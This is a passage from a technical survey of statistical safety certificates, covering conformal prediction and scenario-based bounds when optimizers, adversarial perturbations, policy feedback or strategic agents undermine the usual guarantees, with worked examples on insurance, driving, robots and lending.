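Reweighting doesn't solve the problem either. When the learned constraint stops the optimizer, the chosen decision lies exactly on the boundary of the permitted set. Thind and colleagues prove that, for almost every calibration sample, random points land on this boundary with probability zero. The density ratio that Tibshirani and colleagues' method uses as a weight therefore doesn't exist, and neither does a finite κ. An optimizer that randomizes its choice, with a density capped at κ times the calibration density, would avoid this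 problem but usually find worse solutions.

They tested 90% margins on three simulated problems: a methane reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant with a minimum product flow, and Hanoi's water network, where every junction needs enough pressure. The margins covered 89% to 94% of random designs, as intended. But adding them hardly changed how often the optimizer's design broke the true constraint. The rate fell from 48.8% to 48.5% for the reactor, 36.6% to 35.2% for the plant, and 50.7% to 48.5% for the water network.

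A separate experiment on the reactor and the plant tested whether the margins were weak everywhere near the boundary. The margins covered less than 90% of the optimizer's choices in 26 of 30 runs, and only 17% in the worst run. In almost every run with a comparison, coverage of random designs equally close to the boundary was 12 to 70 percentage points higher. Selection by the optimizer therefore explains most of the loss of coverage. When the model was a simple formula, a margin set for 99% coverage did cover the optimizer's choices, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with 90% coverage. When the model was a neural network, even the 99% margin covered too few of the optimizer's choices.

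### Guarantees that hold at every point

If every policy in a set is safe, an optimizer can't find an unsafe one there, however long it searches. Lindner and colleagues' convex hull of demonstrated policies has this property. The proof uses only the fact that an average of numbers within a budget is also within the budget. It involves no probability distribution over policies, so it holds whichever policy in the set the optimizer selects.

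The proof's assumptions matter more when an optimizer searches the set, and the most important is that every demonstrator is safe. If the reward is linear in the features, its maximum over the hull is at a corner, and each corner is a demonstrator. An optimizer rewarded for short journeys may therefore return the feature averages of the most reckless driver, exceeding the safety budget by as much as that driver did. A policy chosen at random from the hull would usually exceed it by less. Adding demonstrators enlarges the hull but also raises the chance that at least one is unsafe. If each demonstrator independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, that chance is 39% with 50 demonstrators and 87% with 200.

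The same fact about corners means that, on a new task with a linear reward, no policy in the hull can beat the best demonstrator for that task. This is a drawback of the guarantee, because people usually run an optimizer to find a better policy than they already have.

Optimization also makes errors in the features matter more. If the features leave out an obstacle in the middle of the road, a random policy in the hull might still miss it, but an optimizer that minimizes distance will drive straight through. The insurer's smallest box has a similar weakness. When hard braking is safe only at low speed, the corner with the highest speed and hardest braking is the point in the box furthest outside the safe region, and a planner rewarded for both will choose it. Sampling error in the demonstrators' averages does limited harm. Lindner and colleagues' finite-sample theorem holds for every policy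 in the estimated hull at once, so optimization can't push the cost beyond the stated margin. But if the planner estimates a new policy's averages by simulation, it will tend to select policies whose costs it has underestimated.

Some statistical certificates hold for every value of one quantity but only on average over another. In Wu and colleagues' scenario route, the one-step bound holds for all states at once, so an optimizer may choose the state, but the disturbance must still be drawn at random from the sampled distribution. Under uniform convergence theorems, the insurer may choose any box after seeing the data, but the next trip must still be a random draw. Whether such a certificate still applies under optimization depends on which quantities the optimizer controls and whether the guarantee holds for every value of them.

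### Perturbations of limited size

Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for a limited search. A case is still drawn at random, but an adversary who knows the set may then move the case by a distance of at most r. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for image classifiers and similar models in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes too small for a person to notice can sharply reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal sets.

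The correction is to assume the worst score within the radius. If no permitted move can raise a case's nonconformity score by more than M, the method adds M to the threshold. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) gives the usual proof in two steps. The original case scores below the ordinary threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it does, the moved case scores below the raised threshold. For example, if the insurer's score is the distance from the average trip, moving a trip by r changes its score by at most r, so M = r.

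For a neural network, M is hard to calculate and may be very large. Gendler and colleagues therefore replace the score with its average over random noise added to the input, a technique called randomized smoothing. This average lies between 0 and 1, and they apply the inverse of the normal distribution function to it. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r then changes the result by at most r/σ. With r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, this bound is 0.5, which raises a threshold of 0.90 on the smoothed score to 0.963. More noise lowers the bound but also makes normal and unusual cases harder to tell apart.

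Later work tries to make the sets smaller or faster to compute. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds each score directly instead of shifting the threshold equally for every case. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) covers most perturbations within the radius instead of all of them. This is reasonable against random noise, but an adversary that searches will look for the exceptions. The worst-case calculation still takes a lot of computation for more general losses. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that robust conformal risk control requires computing the worst possible loss within the radius for every calibration case.

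The basic guarantee is an average over calibration samples. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives a version that holds with stated confidence, which it obtains by calibrating at a stricter level,

α − √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality and, as in Luo and colleagues' comparison, greatly overestimates the number of cases needed. The binomial condition also works here, because every case below the ordinary threshold stays below the raised one after the move. For α = 5% and β = 1%, 90 independent cases are still enough if the threshold is the largest score plus M.

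Raising the threshold protects coverage, so safe trips still pass after someone has tampered with their records, but it also lets in more unsafe trips. To guard against an adversary who makes unsafe trips look safe, the insurer would instead calibrate on unsafe trips, find a threshold that at most 5% of them score below, and then lower it by the most that a permitted move can reduce a score. An insurer that wants to guard against both kinds of error would need two thresholds and a human to review the trips that score between them.

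### Adversarial complexity

Robust conformal prediction changes the set to restore a chosen coverage level. With scenario optimization, a designer can also keep the set unchanged and measure how vulnerable it is. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) surround each case with an adversarial region containing every position an adversary could move it to. The adversarial risk is the probability that the region around a new case isn't entirely inside the set. Regions can have any shape and vary from case to case.

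The designer can ignore these regions when drawing the set or try to include them. Requiring the set to contain all of every region would usually mean infinitely many constraints, so Campi and colleagues use a few points from each region, such as its centre and four points on its edge. The risk bound still applies to the full regions.

It depends on the adversarial complexity, k, which is the number of recorded cases that meet at least one of two conditions. Either some part of the case's adversarial region lies outside the set, or one of the points used in the design lies on the boundary or beyond it. The first condition counts observed failures, and the second measures how closely the design fits the sample. For N recorded cases, the bounds come from the equation

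C(N, k) t^(N−k) = (β/2N) Σ C(i, k) t^(i−k) + (β/6N) Σ C(j, k) t^(j−k),

where i runs from k to N − 1 and j from N + 1 to 4N. For k below N, the equation has two solutions. One minus the smaller solution is an upper bound on the adversarial risk, and one minus the larger is a lower bound (or zero, if this is negative). Both hold together with probability at least 1 − β. The theorem requires independent cases and a convex program, and cases must land exactly on any given boundary with probability zero. The lower bound also requires all the points used in the design to belong to the adversarial regions.

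The proof pairs the decision with a list of the sampled cases that fail. This list serves the same purpose as Carè and colleagues' counter for properties that the design ignored, so the insurer's earlier figure also applies here. If four of the insurer's 198 trips determine the box and an adversary could push six others outside it, the adversarial risk is at most 12.1%.

Campi and colleagues first tried the method on 500 artificial data points scattered around a curve. They fitted bands meant to contain new points and let the adversary move each point by up to 0.05, depending on its position. Some bands had to contain every data point, while others could leave a few out in exchange for being narrower. With β = 0.01%, they obtained these bounds:

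| Band | Half-width | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains all points | 0.377 | at most 5.5% | 1.6% to 11% |
| May leave points out | 0.200 | 1.3% to 9.9% | 7.2% to 22% |
| Contains all points, robust design | 0.426 | at most 3.9% | at most 5.5% |
| May leave points out, robust design | 0.247 | at most 11% | 2.5% to 13% |
| Contains all points, robust design with enlarged regions | 0.460 | at most 4.4% | at most 4.4% |

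A robust design made the first band 13% wider and halved the upper bound on its adversarial risk. The intervals for the two designs overlap, so the bounds alone don't prove that the true risk fell.

The second test used NASA flights of a small remotely piloted aircraft that the pilots deliberately stalled. The band predicts lift from the aircraft's angles to the airflow. Campi and colleagues trained it on 1,350 measurements from 12 flights and chose adversarial regions to match the typical differences between flights. The ordinary design had an adversarial complexity of 108 and an adversarial risk between 4.8% and 12.0%. A robust design, whose band was 18% wider, reduced the complexity to 14 and the upper bound on the risk to 2.93%. On 5,000 measurements from four other flights, the ordinary band failed on 1.92% and the robust band on 0.34%.

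These test rates are for single points, while adversarial risk concerns whole regions, so Campi and colleagues multiplied the rates by four to make them comparable. This put both rates inside the certified intervals, but they acknowledge that the adjustment is rough. The 1,350 measurements are roughly independent draws from the records of 12 flights, so the certificate describes new measurements from those flights. How well it carries over to other flights depends on whether the adversarial regions are large enough, and 12 flights are a small sample for judging that.

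### The price of an average movement

A limit on how far every case can move is often unrealistic. A Wasserstein distance of μ limits only the average movement. Campi and colleagues prove that a shift of this size adds at most μ/R to the adversarial risk for regions of radius R.

To see why, pair each case from the original distribution with one from the new distribution so that the average distance within pairs is μ. (If no pairing achieves this exactly, some come as close as we like.) By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart, because a larger share would by itself push the average above μ. Now consider a new case that falls outside the set. If it is within R of its partner, then the region of radius R around the partner isn't entirely inside the set, which is exactly the event that adversarial risk measures. Otherwise, the pair is one of the exceptions.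 So

risk after the shift ≤ adversarial risk for radius R + μ/R.

Suppose the shift changes speeds by 0.1 km/h on average. With R = 5 km/h, the penalty is 2%, but the insurer has to count every recorded trip within 5 km/h of a speed limit as a potential failure. A smaller R reduces this count but raises the penalty. Keeping the penalty to 5% requires R to be at least 20 times the average change in speed.

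The inequality holds for every distribution within distance μ at once, so it remains true even if an adversary studies the finished set before choosing the distribution. It also applies when the new cases lie exactly on a boundary, where density ratios don't exist. It therefore covers an optimizer that starts from random cases and moves them by a small average distance. The same argument works for unsafe cases inside the set, but the first term becomes the chance that a random case lies within R of an unsafe permitted case. Estimating that chance requires knowing which nearby cases are unsafe.

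To see how loose the bound is, Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points from a disk of radius 1 and took their convex hull as the set. For μ = 0.001, they tried 30 values of R, dividing β among them, and the lowest resulting bound on the risk was 20.9%. They then looked for a harmful shift. Moving the outermost probability to the edge of the disk produced a risk of 7.2%. Moving probability from just inside the hull to just outside it produced 11.8%, because none of that probability was already outside. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound was 6.6%, and the more harmful of the same two shifts produced 3.7%. In both cases, the bound was less than twice the risk from a shift constructed by hand.

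Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply both results to reachable sets, which are meant to contain every state a system will visit over a period. Each case is a whole trajectory, which fails if it leaves the estimated sets at any step. They simulated 1,000 trajectories of 25 steps and let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 0.03. Because the estimated sets are convex, they only needed to check the corners of each perturbation region. Failure rates in new simulations stayed below the certified levels for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides). The rates also stayed below the bound when the distributions of starting points and disturbances changed slightly. This coverage guarantee supports a safety claim if the estimated sets contain no hazards. Pantazis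 and Chong acknowledge that the penalty can become large under bigger shifts unless the designer adjusts R.

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) studies a car park that uses the batteries of parked electric cars to store energy for nearby households. The manager plans when to buy and sell energy without knowing when cars will leave. A plan fails if the stored energy exceeds the remaining capacity or can't cover the losses from departing cars. In simulations on 40 shifted distributions, the robust plan's average failure rate stayed below its certified level. An ordinary plan failed much more often and, with 2,000 training cases, exceeded that level. The certified bound covers the worst distribution, so the average over 40 is an easier test than the worst of them would be.

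### Testing many times on the same data

An optimizer can also search the calibration data. Suppose the insurer tests a box on 90 trips, finds one outside it, changes the box to include that trip and tests again on the same 90. After enough rounds, no test trip falls outside, whatever the true violation probability. In the extreme case, the set could be 90 tiny disks, one around each test trip, which would pass the test but reject almost every new trip.

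How much harm this does depends on what the insurer learns from each test. If it lists 100 boxes before seeing the data, it can divide β by 100, which raises the requirement from 90 clean trips to 180. The same correction works if the insurer designs each box after the previous test, as long as it learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. It then designs a new box only when every earlier test has failed, so the whole sequence of boxes is in effect fixed in advance.

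If the insurer also learns from each test how many trips fell outside, there are many possible histories of results, and each can lead to a different box. Ten rounds then require about 1,360 trips by the same method of adding up failure probabilities, slightly more than the 1,350 needed for ten fresh batches of 135. If the insurer learns which trips fell outside, no correction of this kind is possible, because it can copy the test set into its design.

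The scenario methods have the same problem. In the car-park study, Pantazis and colleagues compare 30 radii and divide β by 30, which is correct. But their algorithm can repeat the comparison with more data or a different penalty for violations until the certificate reaches its target, and the division by 30 doesn't cover these repeats. If the schedule of changes is fixed in advance, dividing by the number of rounds as well would be enough. Their overall β is 0.001%, so ten uncorrected rounds would only raise β to 0.01%.

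In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to answer many adaptive questions from one dataset. An analyst develops ideas on training data and submits questions to someone who guards a separate holdout set. If the training and holdout answers are close, the analyst gets the training answer and learns almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise the analyst gets the holdout answer with random noise added. The noise limits how much any answer depends on any single case, which makes it hard to fit a design to the holdout set. Very roughly, the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of holdout answers given. If each test uses a fresh batch instead, the number grows at least in proportion to the number of tests.

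For safety certificates, using fresh data often takes fewer cases than reusing old data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single failure rate to within 2.5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes about 4,240 cases, and adding noise or allowing for repeated questions raises that number. With the same number of cases, the insurer could run 27 separate tests, each on a fresh batch of 155 trips, and certify that any box that passes has a failure rate of at most 5%. But these tests allow no failures, so a box with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass only 2% of the time.

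Thind and colleagues use fresh data to certify optimized decisions. They treat the objective, such as a set of prices, as random and count the optimizer's decision for one objective as a single case. They use one batch of objectives to size each candidate safety margin so that all candidates cost the same, and a second batch to pick the candidate with the fewest violations. They then solve 300 new problems with the chosen margin, check each answer against the true simulation, and apply the binomial formula. The certificate therefore accounts for how the optimizer behaves, including its tendency to end up on the boundary.

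They tested 40 margins across several cost levels and runs, so they divided β = 5% by 40. To certify a failure rate of at most 12%, they could then allow no more than 19 violations in 300 problems, whereas a single test at 95% confidence would have allowed 26. They rechecked 22 certified margins and eight rejected ones on new problems. None of the certified margins failed more than 5% of the time, and the rejected ones failed between 13% and 20% of the time.

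At one cost level, choosing and certifying a margin took 1,800 runs of the true simulation. The certificate covers the failure rate averaged over the objectives, so the rate may be higher for a group of users with unusual goals. If the future mix of objectives differs from the tested one, the total variation penalty applies. A different solver, or the same solver with more starting points, may return different decisions, so the engineer would need to certify again.

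## When updating the policy changes the data, 2022 to 2026

Recertifying after every change helps only if the new data describe the policy that will use the new certificate, but they often describe the previous policy. Suppose a self-driving car predicts the paths of nearby drivers and keeps a margin around each one. Its engineers calibrate the margin while the car drives timidly, and find that 95% of drivers stay within 1 metre of their predicted path. When they then set the margin to 1 metre, the car pulls out closer to other cars, whose drivers brake or swerve more than before. The prediction errors grow, so the certificate no longer holds. The engineers can recalibrate on the new drives, but a new margin changes how the car drives, which changes the data again.

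The engineers cause this shift themselves, unlike a change in the weather. They know exactly how the policy has changed, but they don't know how the other drivers will respond. Researchers have used knowledge of the policy change in two ways. Some reweight the old data by how much more often the new policy takes each action. Others bound how far any policy change can push the score and add that amount to the old threshold.

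### Feedback covariate shift

In 2022 Clara Fannjiang and four colleagues described this problem in biomolecular design and named it feedback covariate shift. A laboratory measures some proteins, trains a model on the results, and uses the model to choose which proteins to make next. The new proteins come from a different distribution than the old ones, and that new distribution depends on the old measurements.

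Tibshirani and colleagues' weights, which reflect how likely each case is to be the new one, assume a shift fixed beforehand. With feedback, the laboratory would have trained a slightly different model if case i had been the new one, because case i would have been missing from the training data. The weight for case i therefore has to use the policy the laboratory would have chosen without it. After several rounds, each possible order of the cases implies a different history of policies, and the exact weight is a sum over all orders, of which there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty cases.

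Even with exact weights, the guarantee is valid only if the policy was chosen without looking at the risk estimates those weights produce. Using the estimates to search for a policy tends to select one whose estimated risk is lower than its true risk.

### Limiting a new policy with data from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is already known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π, which may come from any training process. It then forms a family of compromises between the two. For a cap c, the compromise takes action a with probability proportional to

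min(π(a), c × π₀(a)).

A small c gives back the safe policy and a large c gives the optimized one. (Prinster and colleagues write β for c.)

Suppose the car is at a junction and can either wait for a large gap or pull into a small one. The safe policy takes small gaps 10% of the time and the optimized policy 60%. A loss of 1 means another driver had to brake hard. In 1,000 recorded merges under the safe policy, this happened in 9 of the 900 merges into large gaps and 8 of the 100 into small ones, an overall rate of 1.7%. The engineers want to keep the rate below 5%.

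To estimate the risk of a compromise, they weight each recorded merge by how much more often the compromise would have taken that action. They add one imaginary merge with the largest possible weight and a loss of 1, to allow for the unknown next case:

| Cap c | Merges into small gaps | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 33% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 4.98% |
| 6 | 60% | 5.8% |

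The method starts with the smallest cap and raises it until the estimate exceeds 5%, so here it stops at about 4. To follow the resulting policy, the car draws an action from the optimized policy. It keeps every decision to wait, keeps a decision to take a small gap with probability 4/6, and otherwise draws again. This requires no retraining, and a different limit would change only the cap.

The compromise takes small gaps five times as often as the safe policy. If the engineers knew only that and the overall rate of 1.7%, they could guarantee no better than 8.5%. The estimate is lower because the data show which action caused the hard braking. But this lower estimate depends on having enough data. With 100 recorded merges instead of 1,000, the imaginary merge alone would contribute 4.8% at a cap of 4, leaving almost no room for real incidents.

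The method also assumes that a given action in a given situation has the same consequences under both policies, and that the situations don't change. A car that merges more aggressively may be in different traffic a few seconds later, so a case would have to cover the whole approach to the junction rather than a single moment. If local drivers learn over several months that this model of car pushes in, and start blocking it, the old merges no longer show what will happen when the car tries to merge into a small gap.

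### Losses that can rise and fall

The guarantee from ordinary conformal risk control doesn't apply to the share of false claims in a medical answer, because this share can fall as the rule keeps more claims. Suppose a model makes five claims, and the only false one has the second-highest confidence score. Keeping the top two gives a false share of 50%, but keeping all five gives 20%.

Prinster and colleagues deal with this by searching from the safest setting towards the riskiest and stopping before the first one that fails, even if a riskier setting would pass. They prove that the expected loss is then at most α + Kε, where ε is the average change in the chosen setting when one calibration case is swapped for another, and K limits how fast a loss can change with the setting. K is a property of the outside world, so users may not know it. As stated, the theorem doesn't cover the share of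 false claims, because that share jumps whenever a claim drops out.

When the setting controls the policy instead of the loss, the smoothness condition applies only to the policy, and the cap enforces it. If c rises by 1%, the expression min(π(a), c × π₀(a)) rises by between 0% and 1% for every action, and so does the total over all actions. Dividing one by the other changes each action's probability by a factor of at most 1.01. For losses between 0 and 1, this leads to the guarantee

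expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε,

where ε is now the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case is swapped. If α is 5% and a swap changes the cap by 2% on average, the guaranteed limit is 6.9%. Individual cases can matter much more than that. In the junction example, one hard-braking incident fewer among the merges into small gaps would have raised the cap from about 4.0 to 5.4.

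The guarantee requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past data as draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration samples.

In tests on three kinds of task, the policy method kept violations near or below the chosen limit. In the first, a learner chose which records to label from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and health spending, with a 20% limit on selecting records from a forbidden group. The controlled learner sometimes made more accurate predictions than the uncontrolled one. In the second, an optimizer searched a two-dimensional area with unknown forbidden regions, under a 40% limit. The controlled version stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the optimizer's randomness, while the standard version exceeded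 it.

The third task imitated protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which broke hidden rules and were useless. Without control, the share of useless proposals soon rose above 80%. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer tests. A 60% limit would make no sense for injuries, but here each violation wastes only one test. These experiments show that the method can hold a chosen rate, but not that it can certify the low rates that driving requires.

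### A guarantee for the policy in hand

In November 2026, Guo, Prinster and colleagues published a successor to the earlier method in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They point out that nobody had shown how the earlier method's approximate weights relate to the exact ones, and that an average over calibration samples may give little information about the one policy a company is about to deploy.

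Guo and colleagues calculate the weights from a table with one row per policy and one column per case, where each entry is the probability that the policy would have taken the action in that case. They rescale the rows and columns repeatedly until every row and every column adds up to 1. The last row, which belongs to the candidate policy, gives the weights. This takes little computation, but it is an approximation. Suppose the data contain only two merges, one into a large gap and one into a small gap, and come from two policies that take small gaps 10% and 50% of the time. The exact probability that the second policy produced the merge into the small gap is 90%, but rescaling gives 75%. They report that the error was small in their experiments.

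Their target weights also leave out the effect that different early data would have had on later policies, which distinguishes feedback from an ordinary shift. The calculation shuffles the cases but keeps the original sequence of policies, because retraining the policy for every possible order would be impossible.

To get a guarantee with stated confidence, they estimate how far the data might understate the risk of any candidate. They multiply each case's contribution to the estimated error by random noise, add up the results for each candidate, and record the largest total. They repeat this 2,000 times and use the 90th percentile of the recorded totals as the safety margin for 90% confidence. A candidate may be deployed only if its estimated risk plus the margin is below the limit. If none qualifies, the system returns to a known safe policy. Because the margin covers all candidates at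 once, the engineer can pick any that qualifies.

This guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, so it does not strictly apply after 200 or 2,000 cases. The proof also requires the policies to stabilise over time, which excludes a system that keeps changing substantially. The confidence level applies to each round separately. If the rounds were independent, the probability of at least one policy exceeding the limit in ten rounds at 90% confidence could reach 65%.

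Guo and colleagues tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock picking and multiple-choice questions about safety. Of the methods compared, it had the lowest risk on every task, but it also earned the lowest reward on diagnosis and question answering. The question-answering test replayed a fixed series of model versions, so only the other two tests involved real feedback. On diagnosis, with a 4% limit on missed cancers, a version of the method that controls only the average risk stayed below the limit from the first 50 cases onward. Ordinary importance weights needed far more data to get below the limit.

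A further test, on medical answers with a fixed policy, shows the difference between the two kinds of guarantee. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, Prinster and colleagues' selection rule kept the share of false claims within the limit on average, but not reliably in individual splits. The new method kept the share within the limit in at least 80% of splits, which was its target.

### Adding a bound to the old threshold

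Reweighting fails completely if the policies are deterministic. If the old policy always accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and the new one at 1.5, no recorded run contains the new action, and no weight can correct for its absence. Control engineers therefore use a bound on the score instead.

In the same traffic, with the same drivers and intentions, switching from the old plan to the new one may raise the score of a run. If the increase is never more than M, and q was a valid threshold for the old plan, then q + M is valid for the new one. Robust conformal prediction uses the same worst-case argument, with an adversary in place of the change of policy.

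*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car among pedestrians. The score is the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position during a run. A pedestrian's next position may depend on the car's position and controls, the pedestrian's own position, and private intentions, but it must change gradually with the first three. The change in the pedestrian's path is then at most a constant times the largest change in the car's controls.

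The constant can be very large because each deviation affects the next step. If deviations carry over unchanged from step to step, their total after 50 steps is 50 times the deviation added at each step. If they grow by 10% per step, the total is about 1,160 times the deviation added at each step.

The planner starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, say 2 metres, and narrows it in rounds. The new margin must cover the old threshold plus whatever shift the narrowing itself causes. Suppose that each metre of change in the margin can move pedestrians by at most s metres. Going from margin r to a smaller margin r′ then requires

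r′ = q + s(r − r′), or r′ = (q + sr)/(1 + s).

If the measured threshold is 0.8 metres and s = 0.5, the next margin is 1.2 metres. If pedestrians then deviate by up to 0.9 metres because the car comes closer, the margin after that is 1.0 metres. The guarantee applies in every round, provided the starting margin is safe. Each round's certificate has its own chance of being false, and these chances add up.

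The assumption of gradual change is hard to defend for human behaviour. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues themselves mention that a pedestrian's decision to cross may change if the car accelerates aggressively. A slight increase in speed can make a person who would have crossed stay on the kerb, several metres from the predicted path. A constant large enough to allow for this would make the margin useless. Reweighting can handle such sudden reactions, as long as the safe policy has taken the action often enough for the data to include them.

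### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, take a different approach to the circular dependence between policy and data. Their robot starts with no safety margin. It records its encounters with other agents, computes a conformal threshold from them, drives with that threshold as its margin, and repeats. The method smooths the thresholds from one round to the next. The other agents react to the robot, and for simplicity Binny and Dixit assume that they use the same kind of planner without a margin.

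The process converges if each update changes the data less than the one before. Suppose the true threshold is 1 metre when the robot has no margin, and rises by half a metre for each metre of margin. The successive margins are 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 metres, approaching 2. If the threshold rose by 1.2 metres per metre of margin, the margins would grow without limit. If it fell by 1.2 metres instead, the margins would swing back and forth ever more widely. Averaging the old and new thresholds would stop these swings.

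The safety guarantee applies at the end point, where the margin and the data it produce agree, but can fail before then. In the example that converges, the robot drives with a margin of 1 metre when it needs 1.5. This shortfall is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road with pedestrians.

The convergence proof requires the product of two constants to be below 1. The first limits how far a change in the margin can move the distribution of trajectories, measured by average movement (the Wasserstein distance). The second limits how far the threshold can move in response. Binny and Dixit argue that the second constant is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but a small average movement can shift the threshold much further. Suppose that 94.9% of errors are 0 and 5.1% are 1 metre, so the 95% threshold is 1 metre. If 0.2% of all errors then change from 1 metre to 0, the threshold falls to 0. The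 average movement is only 0.002 metres, so the constant must be at least 500. Convergence therefore needs to be checked in each application.

In simulations with two and three agents, the method's success rate was up to 9.6% higher than that of other planners based on conformal prediction. Binny and Dixit report that it avoided collisions without becoming overly cautious.

### Errors in the robot's own model

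This circular dependence can arise even when a robot operates alone. Many controllers use an approximate model of how the robot moves and add a margin for the model's error. The error depends on which states the robot visits and which controls it applies, and these depend on the margin.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* shows how badly a naive calibration can fail. A vehicle starts at a random position between 0 and 1 on a line and must not go below 0. In the model, an input of u gives it velocity u, but its true velocity is −(1 + x)u, where x is its position, so it moves in the opposite direction. The calibration runs use an input of −1, which moves the vehicle away from 0, so every run is safe.

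In the example, the 95% threshold for the model error is 6.3 for runs of one second. A standard safety controller with this margin (and a decay rate of 1) chooses an input of at least 6.3 − x, which pushes the vehicle to safety in the model but in reality drives it below 0 within 0.12 seconds from every starting position. The violation rate rises from 0% to 100%, and the model error under the new controller is at least 12.6, twice the certified value.

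The remedy is to limit how much the model error may grow in one update, and to change the controller only as far as that limit allows. The guarantee then holds in every round with stated confidence, as in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' planner. It needs no assumption about other agents, because the setting has none, but it requires a bound on how strongly the vehicle's path reacts to a change in the controller.

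### Teams of robots

In November, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extended the method to teams of cooperating robots. Because the robots exchange measurements and react to one another, their errors are strongly dependent, so the method treats each whole mission as one case. If at least four of five robots must keep track of a target, the mission's score is the fourth-smallest of the five errors, so one robot's failure doesn't count against the mission.

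Each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones, has its own margin, but changing one class's margin can affect the errors of all the other classes. The method bounds this effect for each class and adds the bound to that class's old threshold. The guarantee holds for each class separately after every update, so with three classes and a 5% limit for each, up to 15% of missions could involve a failure somewhere in the team.

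Cherenson and Panagou also replace the November 2025 planner's Hoeffding correction with the exact binomial condition. At α = 5% and β = 1%, this reduces the number of runs required per round from more than 920 to 90. Their assumption about the other agents is easier to justify than one about pedestrians, because the designers wrote the software that every robot in the team runs.

| Method | Assumption about others | When the guarantee holds | Tests |
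|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | People react gradually to the car | Every round, from a safe start | Car and pedestrian; quadcopter |
| Binny and Dixit | Agents react, and the reactions die down over the rounds | After convergence | Two and three agents; success rate up to 9.6% higher |
| *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers* | No other agents | Every round | Three control problems |
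| Cherenson and Panagou | Teammates run known software | Every round, for each class | Carrying a load, flying in formation, tracking a target |

In the methods that guarantee safety in every round, the guarantee depends on the bound M during the first runs under each new policy. Once the robot has completed 90 independent runs without exceeding its margin, those runs certify the new policy directly, at the usual 5% and 99% confidence, whether or not the bound was correct. Engineers can't tell from one or two runs that exceed the margin whether the bound was wrong, because the certificate allows 5% of runs to do so. A company that doubts its bound can make the first runs on a closed track or with a safety driver, provided people react to the car there as they would on the road.

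## When agents respond to the boundary, 2024 to 2026

Borrowers, spammers and people who try to misuse chatbots benefit from falling inside a safety set, so if they know or can guess where its boundary lies, they change their behaviour to get inside it. Drivers and pedestrians also react to a self-driving car, but they gain nothing by ending up on a particular side of its safety margin.

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants a score from 0 to 100 and lends automatically to anyone who scores at least 60. In its records, few borrowers who scored at least 60 defaulted. Once applicants learn the threshold, those who would have scored between 55 and 60 move some debt to an account that the bank doesn't check, and they score exactly 60. They are no more likely to repay than before, so a larger share of borrowers default than in the bank's records.

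### Strategic classification and performative prediction

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and three colleagues named this problem strategic classification. Each applicant weighs the benefit of passing against the effort and expense of changing their data, and the bank chooses its rule knowing that they do this. If every applicant can easily gain up to five points, the bank can raise the threshold to 65, and the people who pass will again be those with an original score of at least 60. This works only if the bank knows how many points applicants can gain. Applicants with an original score between 60 and 65 also have to manipulate their data to get a loan they deserve.

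*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and three colleagues, treats strategic classification as a special case of a wider problem, in which the distribution of cases, D(θ), depends on the deployed rule θ. A rule is performatively stable if it is optimal on the data that its own deployment produces. For example, suppose the bank predicts a single default rate θ for everyone and charges interest accordingly. Suppose also that higher interest causes more defaults, so that the true rate is 10% + θ/2. If the bank starts by predicting 0% and retrains on each new batch of loans, its predictions are 0%, 10%, 15%, 17.5% and so on, approaching the stable value of 20%.

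A stable rule is not always the best one. When the bank predicts 20%, its average squared error is 0.16. If it always predicted 0%, the error would be 0.10, because low interest leads to fewer defaults and makes outcomes easier to predict.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge if three conditions hold. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ as the rule changes, its gradient must change by at most β per unit change in the rule or the data, and the data must move by less than γ/β per unit change in the rule. For squared error, γ = β, so the default rate must rise by less than one point for each point of θ. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

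### Calibrating on the worst modelled response

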